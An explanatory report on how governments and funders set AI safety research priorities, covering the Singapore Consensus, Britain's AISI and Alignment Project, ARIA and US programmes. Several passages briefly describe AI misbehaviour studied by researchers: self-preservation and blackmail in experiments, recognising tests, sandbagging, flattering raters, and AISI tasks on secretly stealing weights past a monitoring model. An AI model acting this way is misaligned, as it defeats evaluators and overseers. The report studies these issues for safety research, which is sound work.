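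Open-weight models trail the best closed models by only 3 to 12 months on common benchmarks. A company can add filters to a closed model and block users who abuse it, but if an open-weight model reaches the same capability within a year, these safeguards will have only delayed misuse. Funders therefore have a reason to support tamper-resistant models and resilience, and to prefer projects that could produce something useful within months.

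Bengio and colleagues also single out AI systems that resist oversight. Models that detect tests or exploit loopholes in them now cause practical problems for safety evaluators, and some models in controlled experiments have attempted self-preservation and blackmail. Bengio and colleagues treat these behaviors as possible early warnings, but say that current systems still lack the capabilities for a full loss of control.

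The 2025 edition had a passage on *corrigibility*, which means designing a powerful system so that authorized people can always change its goals or shut it down, and on the theory of how idealized agents reason. The 2026 main report has no such passage and does not explain why. Jaan Tallinn, who gave money to a project on the theory of goal-directed systems in 2025, was among the contributors. A funder cannot tell whether the group had lost confidence in this work or the writers had made room for something else.

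### Research that rivals can share

The Consensus labels many of its topics *areas of mutual interest*. In 2025, Song and colleagues defined these as research and information that developers would want to share widely out of self-interest. A filter that removes child sexual abuse material or weapons instructions from training data is a clear example, because it is easy to share and no developer benefits from having such material. Other examples include reports of serious incidents, thresholds for unacceptable risk, and hardware that lets a company prove what it is running without revealing trade secrets.

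Both editions compare this with aviation. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards, and aircraft manufacturers pool data about accidents. They have good reason to, because a crash can make passengers afraid of flying in general. Bengio and colleagues think a few notorious AI incidents could likewise set back the whole AI industry.

The comparison with aviation works less well in two respects. A plane crash is hard to hide, but when an AI model fails in internal use, the company may be the only one that knows. Lessons from a crash also seldom help anyone build a weapon, while some AI safety research might.

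Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined this second difference in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They identified four dangers for a country that works with a rival on AI safety:

- the research may make AI systems more capable everywhere;
- it may help the rival catch up;
- it may expose secrets;
- it may give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in software that the two countries develop together.

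The first danger is real because the same method can serve both purposes. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it better behaved but also more useful.

Rivals have sometimes shared safety technology successfully. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries gained from avoiding an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. By the same reasoning, a safety method is suitable for sharing if it benefits more than one country and its details reveal little sensitive information. Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification methods and shared technical protocols may meet both conditions, though they did not set out to identify the best areas for cooperation or to study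 the benefits of each.

The Consensus also cites Bucknall and colleagues in support of sharing certain risk evaluations, although they warned that evaluations of chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities can involve national security secrets. The 2025 edition included a similar warning that methods for drawing out a system's most dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. The corresponding passage in the 2026 edition omits this warning and calls better evaluations of dangerous capabilities a shared global interest, though the executive summary makes a general exception for sensitive intellectual property.

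Bucknall and colleagues also distinguish *coordination*, in which parties state common goals and pursue them separately, from *collaboration*, in which they do the work together. The Consensus is an example of coordination. Government AI safety institutes, which have an international network, also collaborate. Singapore AISI's page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a joint project in which the Singaporean and Korean institutes tested whether AI agents could do routine office and customer-service work without leaking data. Across 12 tasks, they found that an agent could complete its task correctly and still mishandle data. The result is modest, but the two institutes had to agree on tasks and on what counted as a failure, which a joint statement would not have required. The two countries are hardly rivals, however, so the project does not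 show that the United States and China could do the same.

### What the contributors agreed to

The Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) hosted the first meeting. Its web page for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives "identifying and prioritising" research areas as a key goal.

Neither edition ranks its topics, though the second comes closer. Besides the three critical subjects, it has a note for policymakers that groups the most urgent research into seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to mental health. But the note lists about 35 lines of research in no particular order. A few remarks elsewhere suggest priorities. For instance, Bengio and colleagues say that current research greatly underemphasizes AI's effects on society, and that work on evaluating dangerous capabilities may be critical within months. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, by contrast,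 asked specialists to rate research areas and published the resulting ranking.

The document also does not set budgets or estimate what any line of research would cost, though it calls for faster public and private investment in safety research as a whole. Most sections summarize the advantages and difficulties of current methods, sometimes bluntly, which would give a funder some help in judging tractability. For example, Bengio and colleagues doubt whether *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of a model's internal workings, offers much practical value that simpler methods lack, but they keep it on the list. They give no figures for how much money or how many researchers each topic already has, so a funder could not use the document to calculate where an extra dollar would do the most good.

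Scientists can agree on research priorities more easily when they don't have to divide a budget. Suppose one scientist would spend 90% of the money on control and 10% on resilience, while another would do the reverse. Both could sign a document that recommends control and resilience. If they had to divide $10m, they would disagree about the split, which is most of what matters to a funder. The drafting method also favours long lists, since the first edition was meant to include the topics that researchers suggested, and no contributor had to give up one topic to gain another.

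Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that "not all contributors agree" on how to prioritize the research. They do not say who disagreed or about what, and they published no votes or minority opinions. The second edition, from 2026, also omits the first edition's account of how far experts differ on the likelihood of losing control. That disagreement bears directly on how much a government should spend on the problem.

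Some proposals come from the people who guided the drafting. Bengio led the research on "Scientist AI", an idea in the control chapter for a system that would have no goals of its own and would estimate whether another system's planned action was unsafe. Tegmark co-wrote the study that the document cites on chains of AI supervisors. Stephen Casper, one of the lead writers, is the most frequently cited researcher in the section on open-weight models. Specialists naturally cite their own work, and more than 100 people had a chance to object, but an idea's inclusion on the list is not independent evidence that it is promising.

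Bengio and colleagues acknowledge gaps in who took part. They wrote in English, with contributors from only some parts of the world, and note that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI.

### Missing knowledge and missing adoption

Both editions cover only technical work on *general-purpose AI*, meaning systems that can do or be adapted to a wide range of tasks. This excludes policy research and the safety of self-driving cars. A narrower scope makes agreement easier, especially between countries with different political systems. But it leaves out questions such as which laws would make companies use existing safeguards and who should pay when an AI agent causes damage.

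These omissions matter more because, according to the 2026 executive summary, "many recent AI incidents have been preventable with existing methods". The chapter on development makes the more cautious claim that established methods such as monitoring and adversarial testing likely could have prevented some incidents. Neither passage gives a count or a list of cases, so the share of preventable incidents is unknown. Even the cautious claim weakens the case for treating every new harm as a reason for new research. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents and known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives were too weak to make companies act.

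Child safety is their clearest example. They describe the science as comparatively mature and say that progress depends mainly on common standards, adoption, and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Making safeguards hard to remove is still a research problem. A commercial image service that lets customers "undress" photographs of classmates can use safeguards that other companies already have, so a research grant would achieve little there. Research might help with open-weight image models, because no reliable safeguard stops someone from downloading one and retraining it to do the same thing.

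Several other problems in the 2026 edition divide in the same way.

| Problem | Missing knowledge | Missing adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Safeguards that survive the retraining of open-weight models | Safeguards at commercial services that lack them |
| Unlabelled AI-generated content | Labels that survive tampering | Common standards, and their use in applications |
| Audits by outsiders | How much access each kind of test requires | Secure access of the kind that engineers already know how to provide |
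| AI agents on the web | Ways to detect and remedy harmful behaviour | Respect for the files in which websites tell automated visitors what to avoid |

The first column gives funders a research agenda, but some of the quickest gains may be in the second. Bengio and colleagues try to bring part of the second column within the scope of research by asking why companies fail to apply safeguards they already know about. Little is known about this because outsiders rarely see how companies make such decisions. Even after researchers found the answer, someone would still have to work out which rules or incentives would change those decisions, and the document excludes that kind of policy research.

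The organizers have partly made up for this by adding a companion report on AI agents that focuses on practice rather than research. It sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires, and describes how companies apply them. The report may help companies that want to act, but companies are not required to follow it.

### The case for an unranked list

Defenders of the Consensus value it for reasons that do not depend on a ranking. Staff of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the Singaporean agency that helped organize the Consensus, argue in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that the 2025 edition gives governments a shared roadmap and a common language, and encourages universities to take up safety research. They call it a living document and a beginning. As hosts, they have an interest in its success, but the benefits they describe are plausible.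 Researchers who define "control" or "verification" differently cannot easily compare results, and both editions include a glossary.

There is also a good argument against ranking the topics at all. A single order would suit few funders, because they have different purposes and strengths. A defence ministry may reasonably put cyberattacks first, while a children's charity would start with abuse images. Trying to agree on an order might also have driven away some of the Chinese or American contributors, and keeping the support of both sides may be worth more than having a ranking.

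This argument justifies the list as a set of options. It does not help a government decide which of two worthwhile programmes to cut, and it is hard to reconcile with the hosts' stated goal of prioritizing. The writers could also have reported disagreement without imposing a ranking. For example, they could have asked each contributor to divide an imaginary $100m among the four areas and published the range of answers. Governments could then have seen how closely the contributors agreed about priorities.

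The Singaporean agency's own staff say that Southeast Asia needs to address areas of governance beyond the Consensus, and that research should take account of regional needs. A ministry with few AI specialists could use the Consensus to learn what work exists and what its terms mean. Before issuing a call for proposals, it would still have to decide what it is responsible for and what its researchers can do well.

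## How Britain turns security concerns into research questions

A public body whose job is to protect the country can use that job to choose research topics. Its staff can ask which threats AI might make worse, what officials would need to know to counter them, and which of those things nobody knows yet. The unknowns become the research topics. Staff never have to weigh a study of hacking against a study of unfair hiring software, because another department handles unfair hiring. This avoids a lot of argument, but it works only if ministers have defined the job well and the other department does its share.

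The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in November 2023, works largely by turning security concerns into research questions. Another British public funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), instead lets a programme director choose a speculative technical idea to fund.

### From a threat to an experiment

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, written in 2025, favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and risks that the most advanced AI makes markedly worse. AISI also considers whether a government-backed organization is best placed to deliver a solution. This last test helps identify neglected research without measuring anyone's spending. For example, AISI can plan its research with the National Cyber Security Centre and the security services, which few universities can do.

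These tests led AISI to six risk domains.

| Domain | Concern | An example of the research |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | AI helps people attack computer systems | Comparing novices who have an AI model with novices who have only the internet |
| Dual-use science | Scientific AI helps someone do harm | Not published |
| Criminal misuse | AI helps with crimes such as fraud | Testing whether models answer requests for help with embezzlement |
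| Autonomous systems | AI does harm without human oversight, or escapes control | Testing whether a model could copy itself across the internet |
| Societal resilience | Widespread use of AI disrupts institutions and the economy | Tracking where people rely on AI too much |
| Human influence | AI manipulates or deceives people | Measuring the effects of chatbots that seek a relationship with the user |

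On cybersecurity, AISI staff first work with government experts to describe attacks that could do serious damage, such as one on critical infrastructure. They list the abilities a model would need to assist each attack and how skilled its user would have to be. Then they build tests of those abilities. AISI had more than 80 automated tests when it published the agenda, and the hardest required roughly the skill of a cybersecurity expert.

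Automated tests are quick, but they often underestimate what a model can do for a capable attacker, who would keep working with it. Teams of cyber and AI specialists therefore also test models by hand and record how little human help a model needs to finish a task. These tests do not show whether a model would enable a novice to carry out an attack, so AISI plans the comparison in the table. The result would matter for policy because models that help novices would create attackers whom the police and security services are not watching, while models that help only experts would lead to more attacks from the sort of people they already watch.

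AISI's work on crime shows why the comparison is needed. Staff wrote questions that a criminal might ask, reworded them many times, put them to various models, and had another model grade the answers. This method measures whether a model complies, but not whether its advice would help someone embezzle money. AISI acknowledged the limitation and planned studies with human participants here too.

For autonomous systems, AISI borrowed *fault tree analysis* from the nuclear and aviation industries, where engineers start with an accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. AISI's researchers divided an AI system's ability to copy itself across the internet into smaller abilities and wrote 50 test tasks to cover them. In one, a model must do a legitimate job while secretly stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, without a second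 model noticing. This method can cover only the routes researchers thought of, and a model that passes every small test may still fail to put the steps together.

AISI also finds research questions by writing *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. It sketched one for an imaginary AI agent working inside an AI company, to show that the agent would not leak data. The argument needs three claims to be true:

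- the testers who attacked the system brought out its full ability to steal data;
- the safeguards work at least as well in real use as they did in the tests;
- the developer was cautious in predicting real behaviour from test results.

Each claim that nobody can yet support becomes a research problem. The first claim fails, for instance, if the model deliberately performs badly in tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. AISI therefore wants tests for models that misbehave too rarely for a small sample to catch, wait until a date when testing should be over, or recognize a test. Finding questions this way is better than listing interesting topics, because researchers know from the start which decision the answer would affect.

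The agenda does not rank the six domains or divide a budget among them. AISI also withheld some of its methods and objectives, and all details of its dual-use science work, because they are sensitive. Secrecy is reasonable for research on biological weapons, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether AISI is asking good questions about one of the gravest threats.

### What the new name changed

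On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at a security conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the renamed institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

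Kyle added that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the institute had been doing little of the research that the government ruled out. The announcement did not name any project that would stop.

The stated purpose became narrower. Under the old name, the UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* described the aim of AI safety as protecting society from "present and future harms", a phrase broad enough to include discrimination. In March 2025, the first grant fund under the new name offered £5m, with up to £200,000 per project. *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, from DSIT, the department that runs the institute, presented it as a national security fund. But the fund's topics included failures of AI in finance, healthcare and energy, which a fund for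 AI "safety" could also have covered.

AISI's agenda, which came after the renaming, is also broader than the word "security" suggests. Societal resilience, which includes labour market changes, was a new activity for 2025, and the work on human influence covers emotional attachment to chatbots.

Bias dropped out of the institute's work while fraud and abuse images, which already hurt people, became more prominent, so the government was not separating present harms from future ones. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, it contrasted the institute's role with separate work on *AI assurance*, meaning checks that organizations are adopting AI safely and responsibly. Leaving bias out of the institute's mission is sensible only if another body takes it on. Research on biased welfare software might fit within the assurance work, but the government did not promise that it would be included.

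### The Alignment Project

AISI does much of its research in-house, but in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers with over £15m from governments, companies and philanthropies. AISI's *Our priority research areas* begins with two questions, one about control and one about alignment. The control question is how people can stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if the systems try to take them. The alignment question is how people can design systems that do not try.

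The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) divided its research agenda by academic discipline because it wanted help from people who had never thought about these problems. One such problem would arise if a model learned to flatter the people who rate its answers.

- An economist could treat it as a strategic agent and ask which incentives would make honesty its best policy, the approach of AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*.
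- A psychologist could study the raters, whose biases and limited attention end up in the training signal. AISI's *Cognitive Science* asks for ways to reduce such errors.
- A learning theorist could investigate whether a model that scored well in training will behave badly in new situations, a problem in AISI's *Learning Theory*.
- A specialist in the inner workings of models could look for signs that the model is lying, and for reasons to expect the same method to work on later models, as in AISI's *Interpretability*.

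AISI gave some disciplines much more detailed guidance than others. It warned applicants not to take this as a sign of importance, since the level of detail mostly reflected what its staff and their collaborators had already worked on. Open Philanthropy's list of 21 areas had the same bias. AISI reduced the effect of the bias in its own guidance by accepting any project that addressed one of the two questions, even if AISI hadn't listed the topic.

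AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives five criteria for a proposal:

- *relevance* to the project's aims;
- *feasibility* within the proposed time and budget;
- *innovation* that goes beyond small improvements to existing work;
- *actionability*, meaning concrete outputs and a plausible way for people to use them;
- a team and budget likely to deliver the work.

None of these covers how much a project would reduce risk per pound, as the Future of Life Institute's rule did in 2015, or whether the work would happen without the grant. So AISI made its main judgement about importance when it wrote the two questions, and the reviewers then mostly looked for good projects.

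AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that staff shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13. Staff therefore rejected most applicants based on a short form, which allowed up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the expected results and 200 on the budget. The published timetable left one week between the deadline and the shortlist, so reviewers had very little time for each proposal if AISI kept to it.

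Shortlisted applicants spent about four weeks improving their plans with a *research sponsor*, an expert assigned by AISI. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. By February 2026, new donors had raised the total funding to £27m, an average of about £450,000 per project. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the winners were in only 8 countries.

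The winners use a wide range of methods. Economists at Yale and MIT are modelling how an AI system adapts to its users over time, and what would happen if it were made to forget things. Two Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building the "Scientist AI" that also appears in the Singapore Consensus. Bengio is also on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The board guides the fund's direction, and its members may not have chosen grants, but AISI did not explain in its announcement how it handled the conflict of interest.

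The government promised a second round for summer 2026, and in March AISI still expected one. By August, AISI had posted a notice on *The Alignment Project* website that a similar programme was "unlikely" that year, though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. The notice gave no reason. This uncertainty may deter researchers from entering the field, since a mathematician who might move into alignment for steady funding may be less willing to do so for a single grant.

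### ARIA's bet on mathematical proof

ARIA pays for research that other funders might consider too speculative. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, an ARIA programme must offer a capability that would change what people think is possible or valuable, have the potential for massive social and economic returns, and be unlikely to succeed without ARIA. The last condition is a stricter test of neglectedness than AISI's, since a programme can fail it even when nobody else has started the work.

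The £59m Safeguarded AI programme grew out of a thesis by its first director, David "davidad" Dalrymple. He proposed that people could trust AI in critical uses if it came with a mathematical proof of safety. For example, an AI system might design a controller for a power grid. Engineers would first need a *world model*, a mathematical description of the grid that includes uncertainties such as the weather. They would also need a *specification* of the safety requirements, such as keeping the chance of a blackout on any day below one in a million. The AI would then produce the controller along with a *proof certificate*, an argument that the controller meets the specification within the world model. A simple program could check the certificate, so nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote it.

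The weak point is the world model. If the engineers forgot that trees fall on power lines, a correct proof would not rule out a blackout from that cause. A sceptic might doubt that anyone can model hospitals or financial markets well enough for a proof to mean much. The Alignment Project could give an approach like this one of its 60 grants, but ARIA built a programme on it. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that the agency hired mathematicians from many universities to create the necessary languages.

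In 2025, ARIA also planned to give one organization £18m to develop the AI that would do the modelling and proving. It had already funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months on proposals (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*), and its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) set a final deadline of 1 October. Shortly before the deadline, the programme director concluded that he would probably select nobody. He said in an interview with ARIA (2025) that commercial models were improving so fast that he expected many of the capabilities he wanted to fund to arrive "by default". When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping immediately.

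They stopped. ARIA put more effort into the mathematical tools, and Nora Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist, succeeded Dalrymple as director. ARIA maintains that the core mission is still to build "a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI", but the emphasis has moved from showing that advanced AI systems could have verifiable safety guarantees. ARIA now wants fleets of AI agents to check critical software and machinery, probably beginning with cybersecurity and microelectronics.

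Owen Cotton-Barratt's advice to forecast which work the field will soon have plenty of would support this decision. A committee might have awarded the £18m only because it had promised to. But the decision left the applicants worse off, and a director with the power to drop plans after one conversation may also drop good ones. The forecast was right if commercial models turn out to be good enough at building world models, which is harder to check than their ability to write code.

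### The October 2026 package

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government announced about £600m for AI. The items in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) add up to £621m. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the Treasury's descriptions.

| Item | Amount | Purpose | Research on AI risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing, research and technical standards | Largely |
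| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Using AI to detect and track biological threats | Mostly research on biology |
| Other biosecurity | £65m | Surveillance and medical countermeasures | No |
| National vulnerability centre | £70m | Finding weak points in infrastructure and the economy | No, mainly operations |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Cyber defence by AI agents, including £25m for innovators | In small part |
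| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m | Investment in British AI companies | No |
| Research procurement | £60m | New products for healthcare, AI security and safe adoption | In part |
| AI Economics Institute | £23m | Research on jobs, growth and living standards | On economic effects |
| Other items | £63m | Chip design, a health prize and local AI projects | No |

Security accounts for £415m, two-thirds of the total. Biosecurity gets £165m of this, cyber defence £130m and AISI £120m. Only AISI's share is clearly for studying the risks of AI itself, and part of that will pay for routine testing and standards. The biosecurity lab treats AI mainly as a tool, and could be useful in a natural pandemic even if no AI model ever helped anyone make a pathogen.

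Ministers put more new money into defences against attacks and outbreaks than into making AI systems trustworthy. This does not show that they consider biology the greatest danger, because laboratories and vaccines are expensive, while alignment theorists mostly need salaries and computing time. The sums also add to existing budgets, so they are not the government's total spending on each risk. The Treasury did not mention new money for the Alignment Project, although AISI could spend some of its £120m on grants.

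Recent events probably made the package easier to defend. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that, two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web relies on. But the package was not simply a reaction to that scare, since its Cyber Shield dated from May, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026).

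The total grew in the chancellor's Budget. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by techUK, an industry association that had asked for more AISI funding, put it at over £700m. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also listed £40m for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. That money is for handling incidents, though the unit's investigators may well discover things that researchers need to know.

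### When companies help to pay

OpenAI gave £5.6m to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of its total funding. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also fund it. Much of the research concerns whether products like theirs will be safe, so a critic can reasonably ask whether the companies are buying influence over their own inspectors.

Such influence could be subtle. A company has commercial reasons to want methods for controlling powerful models, because it could then sell those models. It has less reason to want evidence that some models should not be built, and neither of the Alignment Project's two questions covers that. OpenAI almost certainly didn't cause the omission, since AISI published the questions more than six months before the government announced OpenAI's contribution. But companies are more willing to fund an agenda that suits them.

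There are good arguments for taking the money. Firms that create a risk ought to help pay for reducing it, and British taxpayers cannot match their resources. The broadcaster CNA pointed out that Anthropic alone had operating expenses of more than $12 billion the previous year, about 15 times the whole October package. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, argued that the hardest problems need independent teams that test different assumptions. That is a good argument for outside research, but it does not depend on OpenAI having a say in who receives the grants.

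As safeguards, AISI published its topics and criteria in advance, used expert reviewers, and has 16 funders, so no company can dominate. The final panel was independent of the research sponsors who had helped applicants with their proposals, so sponsors could not judge work they had contributed to. That independence did not extend to the companies, and AISI allowed every funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". A company could decline to support a study likely to embarrass it, though another funder might step in. AISI did not explain how the funders used this right when it announced the winners. Putting all company money into a common pool, with no company scoring applications, would be a stronger protection.

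OpenAI and Anthropic will give the biosecurity lab up to £200m in model credits, twice what the government is spending on it. Credits are worth less than cash because the lab can spend them only on the donors' models, and they probably cost the companies much less than their face value. The day the package became public, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned against letting "tech barons" do as they like, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. Yet the lab may build its methods around the two companies' products, which would make it hard to switch when the credits run out. Meanwhile, the government relies on AISI to test those companies' models. The lab could stay free to switch by running its main tasks on competing and open-weight models from the start, even while the donors' models are free.

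## How the United States and other governments choose research themes

In Britain, one institute with a defined job chooses much of the publicly funded research on AI safety. The United States spreads the choice among many agencies, and a topic usually goes through three steps before research begins. The White House publishes a plan that names broad themes. An agency such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) turns a theme into a call for proposals. Outside experts then read the applications and advise the agency on which to fund, a procedure called *peer review*.

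The experts who review proposals act last and have the least discretion. They can compare two plans for testing self-driving cars, but they can't decide that the money should go to research on chatbots instead. When NSF invited proposals for new AI research institutes, it limited the 2024 awards to astronomy and the 2025 awards to materials science and "Strengthening AI". An economist who wanted to study AI's effect on wages had no theme to apply under, however good the idea.

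The main US plan for AI is the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan. According to CDO Magazine (2025), the government introduced it in 2016, and the first Trump administration updated it in 2019. The Biden administration updated it again in 2023. The plan provides no funding. A yearly memo on research priorities probably matters more to agencies, because they must consider it in their next budget requests. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) leads on the plan and helps write the memos. The news site MeriTalk reported that the memo for fiscal 2027 put AI at the centre, and Edwards's *White House OSTP Report Offers Recommendations to Revitalize R&D Enterprise* (2026) lists nine priority areas in the memo for fiscal 2028.

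### One NSF programme from call to awards

In February 2023, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20m over two years for research on the safety of systems that use machine learning, from medical software to self-driving cars. NSF ran the programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5m grant for it, a quarter of the planned total.

NSF considered the assurance from ordinary testing too weak. Developers usually test a model on a fixed set of examples, which can't cover conditions that nobody foresaw, and checking every possible input may be impossible. NSF therefore wanted methods that systematically generate realistic but difficult situations, monitor a system for odd behaviour once it is in use, or inspect its internal logic. One failure it hoped to prevent was "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is the worry behind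 much alignment research.

NSF let each team choose its own definition of safety but required the team to state it in plain English. It listed some acceptable notions, including robustness, resilience to rare and extreme events, and reliability when people make mistakes. The team also had to specify the conditions under which its safety claim would hold, supply a method for checking the claim, and explain how it would validate that method. For example, a team working on delivery robots might promise that a robot will hit a pedestrian less than once in ten million crossings. It might assume dry roads and low speeds, write software that estimates the collision rate from simulated crossings, and compare the estimates with the behaviour of a real robot. If a proposal lacked any of the required parts, NSF would return it without review.

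NSF excluded projects that would make systems safer only by making them more accurate, and all research on securing systems against adversaries. Excluding security research is surprising, since both Hendrycks and Open Philanthropy have treated it as important. NSF may have thought that its other programmes covered the subject.

A programme officer and usually three to ten outside experts review each NSF proposal. They judge whether the work could advance knowledge (*intellectual merit*) and whether it could benefit society (*broader impacts*), and a proposal must do well on both. In this programme they also judged the safety claim and the plan for testing it. The officer treats the reviews as advice and makes a recommendation to a division director. NSF's criteria, like those of Britain's Alignment Project, did not include risk reduction per dollar or whether someone else would fund the work.

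The two donors could observe the review and read the proposals and unattributed reviews, but NSF made the decisions, and the donors' employees could not take part in any proposal. These rules were stricter than the Alignment Project's, which let funders score applications. The donors may still have influenced the programme through its theme, since NSF described it as building on the partners' joint goals, and helping to choose a theme determines much of what can be funded.

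### Eleven awards, two on generative AI

NSF (2023) announced the first awards on 31 October 2023. Eleven projects at 15 institutions shared $10.9m, or about $1m per project. The grouping below is approximate and is based on the short summaries in the announcement.

| Subject | Awards | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems | 4 | Software that watches a robot and intervenes when it is about to do something unsafe (Princeton) |
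| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | 2 | Safety guarantees for a family of methods that now lack them (Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State) |
| Unfamiliar data or surroundings | 2 | Detecting inputs unlike those a model learned from (Wisconsin) |
| Generative AI | 2 | Mathematical assurance that systems like ChatGPT keep to their intended behaviour (Harvard) |
| Power grids | 1 | Stress tests for rare and unexpected events (Virginia Tech and Berkeley) |

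Most of the money thus went to engineers who were already working on the safety of machines that move or control something. One robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania took part in two of the eleven projects, according to Mallon's *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (2023). ChatGPT had come out only three months before the call, and applicants had three months to write their proposals, which left little time to build a team in a new field.

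The wording of the call probably mattered too. Control engineers have long specified the conditions under which a machine should work and then proved limits on what it can do, so NSF was asking for proposals they already knew how to write. Nobody had a comparable method for a chatbot that will discuss any subject with anyone. Because NSF announced only the winners, it is hard to tell whether reviewers rejected good proposals on language models or received few of them.

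The result is not necessarily bad, because a faulty self-driving car can kill somebody today, and a technique for recognizing unfamiliar inputs may also work on language models. But a funder mainly concerned with highly capable general-purpose AI would have received only a modest amount of directly relevant work for its share of the money.

### Rewriting the 2023 plan

The Biden administration's 2023 plan had one strategy for the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI and another for safety and security. A notice in the Federal Register (2025), published three months after Donald Trump returned to office, invited ideas on how the previous administration's plan could be "rewritten" to keep the United States dominant in AI. OSTP's *Request for Information* (2022) had asked only for help updating the plan.

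The 2025 notice offered twelve examples of possible priorities. Several concerned technical safety, such as robustness in changing environments and research into standards, security and reliability. Others included new kinds of hardware, cyber operations and raising workers' productivity. The list did not include ethics or fairness. It was explicitly open-ended, so people could still propose subjects it omitted, but it indicated which proposals would be welcome.

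The government said it would focus particularly on research that companies are unlikely to fund because it brings no quick profit. This is a rough but sensible way for a public agency to identify neglected research. It is hard to apply to AI safety because AI companies already study how to understand and control their own models, and the notice contained no estimate of what industry spends on any of its twelve examples.

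Anyone could respond within a month, ideally in two pages. Scientific societies often speak for their fields at this stage. The Computing Community Consortium's *Call for Input* (2025), for example, announced that the consortium would submit a response and urged other computer scientists to send their own. The government received 350 comments. Because it reserved the right to reuse them without attribution, outsiders will have trouble telling whose advice it took.

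The White House's list of science-office releases for May to October 2026 does not include a new national AI research plan, so the rewritten plan had apparently still not appeared eighteen months after the consultation opened.

### What the Action Plan added and removed

In the meantime, agencies have worked from the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025. Most of it is about removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology, but one heading calls for "breakthroughs" in interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), control and robustness. The text, which the think tank CNAS annotated in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), makes three recommendations on the subject:

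- a research programme led by DARPA, the US defence research agency, with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI);
- a high priority for these topics in the next national research plan;
- a "hackathon" in which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses.

The administration wants this research to make AI more useful to the military. Even experts often cannot explain a model's output or predict its behaviour, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. Someone who fears that people will lose control of AI could support the same research, but might disagree with the administration about the details. A defence agency will want explanations that an operator can follow in the field, and may care less about a chatbot that feeds a teenager's delusions.

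Other themes became lower priorities. The Action Plan directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks. Bias remains in the plan, but with a different meaning. Officials used to worry about software that treats job applicants unfairly because of their race, and now want federal contractors to show that their models are free of "top-down ideological bias". CAISI, which is part of NIST and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

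A change of government can also affect research that is already under way. In 2025 NSF cancelled many existing grants, notably on misinformation and on diversity in science. The cancellations have probably also influenced how researchers in neighbouring fields describe their work. One of the 2023 safety awards, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, funded algorithms that check the output of generative AI, and NSF advertised that the work would help prevent bias and discrimination. A team seeking money for the same algorithms today would be wise to stress reliability. Some of the apparent turnover in research themes is therefore probably a change in description, and comparing policy documents will overstate how much the research itself has changed.

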